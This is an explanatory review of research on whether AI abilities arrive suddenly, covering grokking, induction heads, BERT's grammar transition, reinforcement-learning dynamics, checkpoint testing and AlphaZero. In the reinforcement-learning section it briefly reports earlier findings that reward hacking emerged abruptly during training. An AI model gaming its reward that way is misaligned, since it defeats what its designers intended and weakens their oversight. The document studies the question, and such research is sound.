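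The theory predicts new abilities but not jumps. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because competence on most tasks improves gradually with scale. An ability that combines several skills can still look more sudden than the skills themselves. In the work on image generators that Nam and colleagues cite, for example, a composite ability depends on the product of several success rates.

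### Percolation in an artificial language

In other theories, one underlying structure supports many abilities. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. Rules determined which entities could have which properties, much as a man can walk but a telephone can't. The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its success at matching subjects, verbs and objects went from almost zero to perfect, and its loss fell sharply. Soon afterwards, it suddenly improved at putting scrambled sentences in order.

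The model learned later which descriptions suited which entities. One theory of this stage uses percolation, the mathematics of how scattered links join into a connected whole. If the model has seen that men can walk and be stoic, and that lawyers can walk, it can infer that lawyers can be stoic. When there are few links between entities and properties, they form small, separate clusters. Once the number of random links passes about √(E × K), where E is the number of entities and K the number of properties, a single large cluster starts to form. For one class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairs.

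So with four times as many properties, the model should need twice as much training to reach the transition. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and found this pattern in how well the model matched descriptions to entities. But for unscrambling descriptive sentences, the training needed to reach the transition was proportional to K^1.5, so four times as many properties meant eight times as much training. The exponent rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities. They have no explanation for this, which is an important gap because unscrambling is the task in their experiment most like the abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue.

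Percolation also predicts a bend in the performance curve, because the largest cluster grows continuously from almost nothing once the number of links passes the threshold. The theory therefore fits results like Du and colleagues' MMLU curves better than it fits an instant change from failure to success.

### When a jump would show in the total

In the artificial language, the total loss dropped visibly because nearly every sentence depended on the same few rules. For the total loss to fall smoothly, it must depend on many skills that each contribute little to it. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) likewise shows mathematically that a sum of abrupt learning curves follows a smooth power law only if the number of tasks is large.

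Under the quantization model, ordinary text easily meets this condition. The Pythia models' loss fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.083. If α has this value, even the most common skill is involved in about 8 per cent of predictions, and from the tenth skill onwards, each removes less than 1 per cent of the remaining excess loss. A skill learned late in the sequence could produce a visible jump only if it were far more common than the power law allows or if many other skills depended on it.

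A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that individual abilities arrive gradually. But these theories support a discontinuity in overall progress only if one skill has unusual weight, where weight means how often the skill helps to predict text. A skill that is rare in text could still matter a great deal for takeoff.

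## Grokking and sudden learning in small networks

A large language model may be learning thousands of skills at once, which makes it hard to observe how it learns any one of them. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on single artificial tasks and recorded what happens inside them throughout training. The best-known experiments show a pattern called grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then fairly suddenly gets them right.

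### The modular-arithmetic experiments

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of mathematical operations. Their main example was division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which counting past 96 returns to 0. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn from the equations how the numbers were related. The researchers trained it on half of the table's 9,312 equations and tested it on the other half.

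Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy hardly improved in the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. At 512 equations per step, the batch size in most of the experiments, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the training set. The climb looks steeper than it was because the graph has a logarithmic time axis, and on a linear axis it would fill most of the run.

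The metric-artifact critique doesn't explain this result. The loss on the test equations rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, then began to fall. By this smooth metric, the network was getting worse for most of the time that its accuracy was flat.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, and each percentage point of data removed in that range lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 per cent makes generalization take five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose closer together. On a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the allotted time even when it trained on 95 per cent of the table.

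### The algorithm behind the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Test accuracy came close to 100 per cent after around 10,000 passes through the training set.

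The network adds by rotating around a circle. It represents a number *a* by the sine and cosine of the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the values for *a* and *b* with the rules of school trigonometry, for example

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when *c* is the right sum.

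One frequency would not separate the answers well, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998, while the right answer would score 1. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the loss much higher, while deleting everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent, so the parts of the output that didn't come from the algorithm were slightly harmful.

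Knowing the frequencies let the researchers go back through training and track the algorithm with two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, so it measures how well the general algorithm works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network does from memory.

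| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. The general algorithm was therefore forming for 8,000 of the 9,400 epochs before the jump. Over that time, the network relied less and less on memorization, even for the training examples, although its training loss stayed flat.

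Nanda and colleagues think the change comes from weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The rotation algorithm needs smaller weights than memorizing answers does, so weight decay gradually shifts the network toward it. Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, as the network sheds the memorized answers. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization (a technique that discourages overfitting).

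### Hidden progress on parities

Grokking combines a delay with a sudden improvement. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied sudden improvement without the delay by giving networks new random examples at every step, which left nothing to memorize. The networks had to solve parity puzzles, like those in Michaud and colleagues' later work, by discovering which *k* of the *n* bits determine the answer. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible trios.

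Most of the networks did no better than guessing for a long time, and then their error fell quickly to zero. The loss followed the same pattern. Two results suggest that training was not a blind search that eventually hit on the right bits. A blind search would sometimes succeed early, but no run in a million trials succeeded near the start. Runs that began from the same weights also took similar amounts of time, even when they saw different examples.

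Barak and colleagues trace the success to a small bias in the first gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights), which on average differs slightly for the bits that matter. In the case they analyse, this difference shrinks with the string length n as n^(−(k−1)/2). It is too small to affect the answers at first, but training keeps amplifying it. For an idealized network, they prove that the error is at least 49 per cent for almost all of the time before success, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

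This progress was measurable as the distance the most-changed weight had moved from its starting value. That distance grew gradually during the plateau and distinguished real learning from training on noise.

In two of their network designs, both wide networks with polynomial activation functions, the error fell steadily from the start, without a plateau. Whether learning is sudden therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

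The networks grokked when the researchers reused a small set of examples instead of supplying new ones. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both still fell sharply after some number of epochs. The delay in grokking thus comes from limited data, but sudden improvement can happen even with enough data.

### Competing explanations of the delay

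Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the size of the weights. They measure it by the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In their account, a network generalizes well only when its norm is near some value w_c, but it can fit the training data at any larger norm. A network with large initial weights quickly reaches a solution that fits the training examples, and then weight decay slowly shrinks the norm. It generalizes after a time

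t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

where w₀ is the initial norm and γ the strength of the weight decay. If the norm starts at twice w_c, a γ of 0.001 gives a delay of about 700 steps, and a γ of 0.0001 gives about 7,000.

This prediction held when they trained one small network to imitate another. The time to fit the training data did not depend on γ, but the time to generalize was inversely proportional to it. They also used the account to produce grokking on ordinary data by enlarging the initial weights and shrinking the training set. It appeared in networks that classified handwritten digits and film reviews and in networks that predicted a property of molecules, though it was usually less dramatic than in arithmetic. Holding the norm at a small value almost eliminated grokking on an arithmetic task.

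Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, used a similar formula to predict when grokking would occur. Across 293 runs, the delay was roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay and to the learning rate. When a network had just memorized its data, they could estimate the remaining delay with an average error of 35 per cent. However, the formula includes the norm that the network will have once it generalizes, so a forecaster needs to know or estimate that norm beforehand.

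*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking less by the total weight norm than by how efficiently circuits use it. A circuit is efficient if it can give the right answer a high score with small weights. The paper proposes that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network will memorize first, and weight decay will then shift it towards the general solution.

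A memorizing circuit has to store more as the training set grows, so it should become less efficient, while a generalizing circuit should not. There should therefore be a critical amount of data at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a network that had already grokked should go back to memorizing if they continued training it on less than the critical amount. Nobody had reported this effect before, and they called it "ungrokking".

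"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" tested its theory mainly on addition modulo 113. As training data increased, memorizing did become less efficient, while generalizing did not. Networks that had learned the whole addition table perfectly fell to near-zero test accuracy when they were trained further on a small enough part of it, an effect the paper calls ungrokking. The change was sharp around a critical dataset size, and the strength of the weight decay did not affect where it occurred, as predicted. The paper also suggested that networks trained near the critical size might generalize only partly, and at least six of 200 runs clearly did, including one that ended at 83 per cent accuracy. The theory allowed this result but did not require it, so it is weaker support than ungrokking.

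Both accounts have trouble explaining grokking without weight decay, which Power and colleagues observed in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues concede that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent itself may have an effect similar to that of weight decay. Liu and colleagues likewise infer some implicit regularization in their molecule experiment, which also used no weight decay.

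Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found a case that is harder to explain by weight norm. They trained a two-layer network on modular addition with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm rose. They propose that grokking happens when a network moves from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, the network's internal features stay almost as they were at random initialization, and it learns only how to combine them, much as linear regression does. It learns new features suited to the task in rich training. A network can therefore fit its training data during lazy training and generalize only later, once its features improve.

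This account predicts that grokking requires poor initial features, a lazy start and an intermediate amount of data. For one simple task with D inputs, a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalize, while a feature-learning one needs on the order of D. Grokking should occur between these two amounts, and it did. Kumar and colleagues also controlled how lazy the training was by multiplying the network's output by a constant. Changing only that constant made grokking disappear or become more extreme, both on handwritten digits and in the kind of transformer Nanda and colleagues had studied. On the digits, they did this without changing the initial weight norm, which suggests that large initial weights matter because they make training lazy.

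Lazy-to-rich training cannot be the whole explanation either. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression, which has no internal features to learn. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking can happen in linear regression with weight decay and derives bounds on the delay. The lazy-to-rich account also describes how training begins, so it does not obviously explain ungrokking, where a network loses a general solution it already has.

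*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) notes that the delay can have different causes even when the learning curves look similar. That seems the most likely way to reconcile the competing explanations. Each works well in the setting its proponents studied, and some of its predictions have held, but *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) still finds no unified explanation in the literature.

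### Gradual internals and sudden behaviour

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is a gradual process rather than a sudden shift. This fairly describes the network's internals, but anyone who tested the network only on new sums would have seen almost no progress for about 9,000 epochs. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity in terms of measured performance, so steady change in the weights does not make a jump in performance continuous, though it could give advance warning of the jump.

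In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, this warning was available only in hindsight. To calculate restricted loss, they needed the five frequencies, which they had found by analyzing the trained network. Another run might use different ones. They also tracked how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing the frequencies in advance, but that measure rose sharply only during cleanup, at the same time as the jump. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly beforehand, and anyone can calculate it without understanding the algorithm, but it doesn't by itself indicate which ability will appear. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come.

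Barak and colleagues' measure is more encouraging because it came from a theory of how networks learn parities and doesn't require knowing which bits matter, but it still depends on having a theory of the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that nearly all demonstrations of internal early warning are still retrospective, meaning that researchers study a finished mechanism and then look for its traces in saved copies of the network.

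There are also good reasons to doubt that larger models would behave like these small ones. Power and colleagues' network had about 400,000 parameters for 4,656 training equations, or about 86 parameters per equation. Nanda and colleagues' network had trained on each of its roughly 3,800 examples 14,000 times by the end of cleanup, under strong weight decay. Kumar and colleagues point out that grokking is impossible with unlimited fresh data, because training loss and test loss fall together. Xu and colleagues show that suitable training settings can eliminate grokking even when data is limited. Experiments on small networks therefore leave open whether anything similar happens when language models train on vast amounts of text.

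The tasks also make a dramatic jump more likely. Liu and colleagues observe that good internal features raise accuracy from about 95 to 100 per cent on handwritten digits, but from chance to 100 per cent on modular arithmetic. When they induced grokking on film reviews, accuracy improved late but less sharply.

Varma and colleagues' explanation of the sharp transition only works if there are no circuits between the memorizing and generalizing ones. They expect a language model to have many kinds of circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. Even on modular addition, some of their networks plateaued several times as they improved, or stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before fully generalizing.

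## Sudden changes during language-model training compared with jumps between generations

Language models also change suddenly while they train on ordinary text, without the repeated examples that grokking requires. In the best-documented case, the change is big enough to show in the average loss.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4, where it stayed. On a geometric average, the extra context therefore made the right token at most 1.16 times as likely before the rise and about 1.5 times as likely after it.

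Induction heads formed in the same window. An induction head is an attention head (one unit of a transformer's attention mechanism) that continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs" came before "Dursley" earlier in a passage, the head raises the probability of "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "Dursley" carries a record of "Mrs". The induction head then attends to positions whose record matches the current token and copies the tokens there. This works even on random sequences, so it doesn't rely on memorized phrases. It can also make predictions worse. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models got much better at completing later mentions of "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

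The loss fell more steeply than usual during this window, leaving a visible bump in a curve that otherwise flattens steadily. Olsson and colleagues point out that the effect of learning arithmetic would be too small to see on such a curve, so a visible bump means predictions changed across a great deal of text.

The researchers also have evidence that induction heads cause the improvement, at least in small models. A one-layer transformer cannot build the two-head circuit, and its in-context learning never improved suddenly. When the researchers altered the attention mechanism so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved suddenly too, and two-layer models improved earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning. The researchers did not repeat this removal test on their full-scale models. They also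 had only about 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, mostly at doubling intervals, so the whole window in which the improvement appears is about as wide as one gap between snapshots. The graph therefore cannot show whether the change in the 13-billion-parameter model was much faster than it appears.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a two-layer transformer trained to label an item using labelled examples in its context. The model first learned to guess between the two labels in its context rather than among all five possible labels. Then its loss dropped suddenly to near zero and its accuracy reached 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

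Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing is predictable. If each training update uses B passages of C tokens, induction heads start to form after about

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, that is about 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed timings had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The change was abrupt under four different measures, including the average rank of the right token among all possible tokens, which gives credit for partial progress. How steep it was depended on the text. With fewer repeated word pairs the heads developed more gradually, and with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer they did not form at all.

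In-context learning has been suggested as an explanation for many of the emergent abilities in Wei's list. It appears suddenly during training, but early and at every model size above one layer. Olsson and colleagues found roughly the same in-context learning score after the transition in a two-layer model as in a 13-billion-parameter model. The transition therefore cannot by itself explain why GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers at 175 billion parameters and mostly could not at 13 billion. Larger models might still use the same heads for more abstract patterns, and Aoyama and colleagues cite work that attributes few-shot learning to a different set of heads.

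Getting the circuit sooner also makes little difference in the end. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes language models that received a round of training before their main pretraining. After 10 million words of pretraining, their perplexity was 45 per cent lower than that of models starting from random weights. After 300 million words, it was only 1 per cent lower. Most of the head start came from one induction circuit, which the other models eventually learned too.

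### Grammar in BERT

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained it from three random seeds, with each run planned for a million steps. In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000.

Two changes occurred during the drop. First, some attention heads began to link grammatically related words. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, for example, they linked "ugly" and "builds" to "nests". Second, soon after this structure formed, the model began to improve sharply on BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. BLiMP scores each pair as right or wrong, but Chen and colleagues report that the transitions remained under continuous metrics.

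Chen and colleagues then trained versions of BERT with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, these models scored 67 per cent on the BLiMP grammar test, compared with 74 per cent for normal ones, and neither sudden change clearly appeared. They conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. The experiment is much stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, but "necessary" is too strong for the test as a whole, because guessing scores 50 per cent and the penalized models kept about 70 per cent of the normal margin over chance.

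The penalized models had an earlier drop in loss, at around 6,000 steps, which suggests they had learned another way to predict missing words. Lifting the penalty in the middle of that drop produced worse models than lifting it before or after, so what happens during a transition can affect the finished model. Lifting it at 3,000 steps produced slightly better models than normal training, though the advantage faded in longer runs.

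### Stages in the geometry of the loss

These studies tracked structures researchers already knew about. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for changes without specifying them in advance. It used the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how many small changes to a network's parameters leave its loss almost the same. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε^λ.

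For a network with two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so dividing ε by 100 also divides the volume by 100. If the loss is w₁², so that w₂ has no effect, λ is ½ and the same change in ε divides the volume by only 10. A lower λ therefore indicates a simpler solution, with more freedom in its parameters.

Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where λ briefly stopped changing, then looked for what the model had learned in each stage.

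| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use word positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that record the previous token developed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The heads that later formed the induction circuit began working together before step 6,500, when the model's outputs and attention patterns still showed no measurable sign of it.

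A stage can be gradual, however. The stage in which induction heads formed lasted 8,500 steps, as long as all the training before it. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be even more gradual. Their method detects only changes broad enough to affect the geometry of the whole network, and researchers still have to work out what each change means.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tried a related approach on the billion-parameter Pythia model, examining its ability to match brackets at all 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training). From one checkpoint to the next, changes in the geometry around the model's components had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much those components affected its answers. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the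 whole model, so the measure is better at showing when the model is changing than which part is responsible.

### Changes hidden by a smooth average

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* separates the loss by example and by direction of movement in parameter space to find groups of examples that improve together. If many examples improve at the same time because the parameters moved in the same direction, they may depend on the same skill.

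The researchers trained a 9-million-parameter transformer to add three-digit numbers and measured the loss on 5,000 output digits every 20 steps. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position, such as hundreds or tens, but didn't isolate the skill of carrying a one. In the best group, 51 per cent of the digits involved a carry. When the researchers also separated the loss by direction, 97 per cent of the digits in the best group did.

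They report that 35.5 per cent of the groups found this way had hidden breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. But the formula dates a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. The 35.5 per cent is therefore the share of groups whose main acceleration came late, not the share that jumped. An improvement in one direction can also coincide with a decline in another, so the model's answers may hardly change. The carrying result is better evidence, because it identifies a real skill that does not show up in the ordinary loss curves.

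The method found groups such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence when applied to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. It requires very frequent checkpoints, which the researchers warn may be impractical for large models.

Hong and Hong (2025) claim a sudden change in an even smaller model in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter network to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. Around steps 230 to 250 of 600, the average length of its correctly spelled words began rising from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, and the variety of its misspelled words peaked. The loss curve showed nothing unusual.

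For their main evidence, Hong and Hong divided the model's output into blocks of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for rare, random events. For correct words, it started near 1 and ended well below it, while for misspelled words it started below 1 and rose towards 1. They take this reversal as a sign that the model had reorganized.

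But the reversal would happen even if the model simply got better at spelling. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a block contains 21p correct words on average, with a variance of 21p(1 − p). The ratio of variance to mean is then 1 − p for correct words and p for misspelled ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the ratio for misspelled words rises from 0.1 to 0.9, however gradual the improvement. Hong and Hong present their measures as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues, but counting a word as correct only if every letter is right is also a threshold metric. The brief disturbance around step 240 appeared in several measures and may be real, but the experiment is weak evidence of a phase transition.

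### Delayed learning in pretraining and reinforcement learning

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters that was trained only once on most of its text. They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and treated a passage as memorized once its loss became low and stayed low. They compared this memorization with the model's performance on tests of mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

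Test performance often started to improve steadily only after the loss on related training passages had levelled off. The timing varied with the material, and the delay was longer for passages that the model memorized later. Li and colleagues found no single moment when the whole model went from memorizing to generalizing.

The timing of the improvements is more informative than their sharpness. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, so each group's score was bound to rise sharply at that checkpoint. With ten checkpoints, a change that took a tenth of the run would also look instantaneous. The researchers acknowledge that, since the model had seen most passages at most once, a low loss on them may already reflect some generalization.

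Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success, gives another reason to expect sudden gains. If the model almost never succeeds, it has almost nothing to learn from. Take the simplest case, a model with a single adjustable parameter whose probability of success is p. If training follows the gradient of the expected reward, then, with time in suitable units,

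dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

A model that starts with a success rate of 0.1 per cent needs about 1,000 units of time to reach 10 per cent, but only 27 more to go from 10 to 90 per cent. After the first 500 units, it still succeeds only 0.2 per cent of the time. The success rate p itself stays low and then rises sharply, so the metric does not create the jump. A model that starts at 1 per cent reaches 10 per cent in about 95 units. A modest improvement in pretraining could therefore determine whether an ability appears during a fixed amount of reinforcement learning.

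Real training is less extreme because it usually mixes easy and hard tasks. What a model learns on the easy ones can help with the hard ones, so average scores may rise gradually. Still, sudden changes at this stage would matter more than the early ones in pretraining because they come closer to the model's release. They may also be unwelcome. Olsson and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward hacking (earning reward in a way the system's designers did not intend) emerged abruptly.

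### Why a sudden change in training need not produce a jump between generations

A transition during training is a change in one model over a number of training steps, while a jump between generations is a difference between two finished models, which may be months apart and differ in computing power, data and training methods. Developers choose how much these factors differ.

A transition during training can take very little calendar time. Induction heads formed over a window of 2.5 billion tokens. A company training a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days would process that many in 24 minutes. Even a change that took 1 per cent of the run would be over in a day, probably before anyone had tested the model for it.

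A sudden change during training separates one generation from the next only if it happens at a level of training that the older model didn't reach. If an ability appears earlier, as with induction heads, both finished models have it. If it appears later, people comparing the two will see a jump, but the jump will be the same size whether the ability took an hour or half the run to develop. A large gap between the models can also produce a jump without any sudden learning, as in the early comparisons of model sizes.

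Many small jumps can also add up to steady progress between generations, as they can in the loss. Suppose a new generation arrives every year and brings 100 equally valuable new abilities, each of which appeared abruptly during training. Overall progress would be steady at 100 abilities a year. If a new model also gained one ability worth as much as those 100 combined, it would be a year ahead of the trend. AI Impacts counts a jump as a substantial discontinuity only if it is more than ten years ahead of the trend, so a single ability would have to be worth more than a thousand ordinary ones.

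A sudden change during training could produce a jump between generations if many tasks depended on the same ability and a model acquired it late in a run larger than any before. Reliability is a plausible candidate. A model that makes an uncorrected mistake in 1 per cent of steps completes a 500-step task 0.7 per cent of the time. If it learned to correct nine in ten of those mistakes, it would succeed 61 per cent of the time, and every kind of long task would benefit at once. If it learned this abruptly near the end of training, the previous generation and most checkpoints of the new model would lack the ability.

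None of the transitions described here fits this pattern. The broad ones came early, with induction heads forming 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training in Olsson and colleagues' large models, and BERT's grammar between 2 and 3 per cent of the way through its planned run. The later changes, such as learning to carry or the delayed improvements in OLMoE, affected particular kinds of material. This is only weak evidence against late, general transitions, because researchers have studied small models in far more detail than large ones, and early training in more detail than late training.

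### What testing checkpoints can detect

Developers can look for transitions by testing saved checkpoints, but this shows only which two checkpoints a change fell between. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) lists checkpoints for the public Pythia models at step 0, at every power of two up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Pythia trained on 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens at each step, so Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads start to form at around step 390, between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. OLMo, another family of open models, has its first trained checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, by which time Aoyama and colleagues think the change is probably over.

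Saving checkpoints at doubling intervals is useful for studying early training but would be a poor way to watch for a dangerous ability. If checkpoints come at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, the last gap covers half the run. A hundred evenly spaced tests in a 100-day run would reveal a sudden change within about a day, if they measured the right ability. Knowing roughly when to look would also help, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* found that different models gain simple skills in a similar order.

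Internal measurements that take little compute could fill some of the gaps between tests. Li and colleagues tracked which of OLMoE's specialized subnetworks processed each training passage. Similar passages took more similar routes as training went on, and this similarity correlated closely with test performance. But with only ten checkpoints, almost any two quantities that rise through training will be strongly correlated, so the result doesn't show that the measurement could be used to predict a sudden gain.

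Testing a checkpoint straight out of pretraining can also miss abilities that the model already has the knowledge for. Li and colleagues gave every OLMoE checkpoint a short round of instruction tuning before testing it, because a model without this tuning often fails to follow the question. A developer watching for abilities that appear only after long reinforcement learning would have to repeat much of that training at each checkpoint, which takes far more compute than running the test.

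## Sudden abilities in game agents, multi-agent learning and image generators

Sudden changes also occur in AI systems that play games, control simulated robots or make pictures. Many of these systems create their own training data by acting or playing against copies of themselves, so what they learn affects what they can learn next. Pretraining on a fixed body of text lacks this feedback, so these systems are a useful check on explanations developed for language models.

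### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learns board games entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates who will win from a position and assigns a probability to each move, and a search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained it on chess for a million steps and looked for human concepts inside the network. They used Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, to score positions on concepts such as king safety and threats, then tested how well a linear formula could predict those scores from the network's internal activity.

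Many of the predictions began to improve at around step 32,000, 3 per cent of the way through training. The network's opening moves changed at about the same time. For the first 25,000 steps, it spread its probability almost evenly over White's twenty possible first moves. It then adopted the standard advance of the king's pawn within about 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the run. By step 60,000, the combined probability of four standard replies to that move had risen from 20 to 80 per cent.

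So both the network's internals and its strategy changed. A threshold metric did not create the change, because a move's probability and the accuracy of a linear prediction both register partial progress. But the change was abrupt only in comparison with the whole run. The researchers saved the network every 1,000 steps, and its adoption of the pawn move rose over ten of these checkpoints.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that good openings bring little benefit until the network can roughly estimate what the pieces are worth, which it learned to do between training steps 10,000 and 30,000. This fits the theories in which some skills are prerequisites for others. Before seeing the measurements, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between versions of the program and noticed a similar order. The version from step 16,000 lost material in bad exchanges, while the step 32,000 version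 evaluated material well but misjudged attacks on the king.

Playing strength kept rising long after the openings had settled. In games that began from sharp, tactical openings, the program's Elo rating rose by 365 points between training steps 32,000 and 64,000, and by another 152 by step 128,000. A 200-point lead over an opponent gives an expected score of about 76 per cent. Three versions of the program are too few to show whether its strength rose smoothly between them.

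The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run, but some choices depended on chance. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known chess opening, two of four runs ended with a strong preference for one reply by Black, and the other two with a strong preference for another.

Sudden abilities do not always appear early in training. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studied AlphaZero on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. About halfway through training, the program got better at using Hex concepts to win. Its understanding of one concept, the bridge (two pieces that the opponent cannot separate), formed about 60 per cent of the way through training, from information the network had already begun to represent.

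### Playing strength in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and rated 2,800 snapshots of them using about 700 million games. Strength did not spike at any amount of compute; a spike might have meant that a network had learned a key insight. On each board, the best rating stayed at the level of random play up to a certain amount of compute, then climbed by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase until it reached perfect play.

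That climb starts with a bend, like the one Du and colleagues found in MMLU scores, but this bend was predictable. Each increase of one in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, and curves fitted to small boards accurately predicted the curves for larger boards.

Elo is the smooth measure in this case, and a threshold score based on it would jump. If an agent starts 1,000 Elo points behind a fixed opponent and gains 500 points with each tenfold increase in compute, its chance of winning rises from 0.3 per cent to 5, then 50, then 95 per cent over three such increases.

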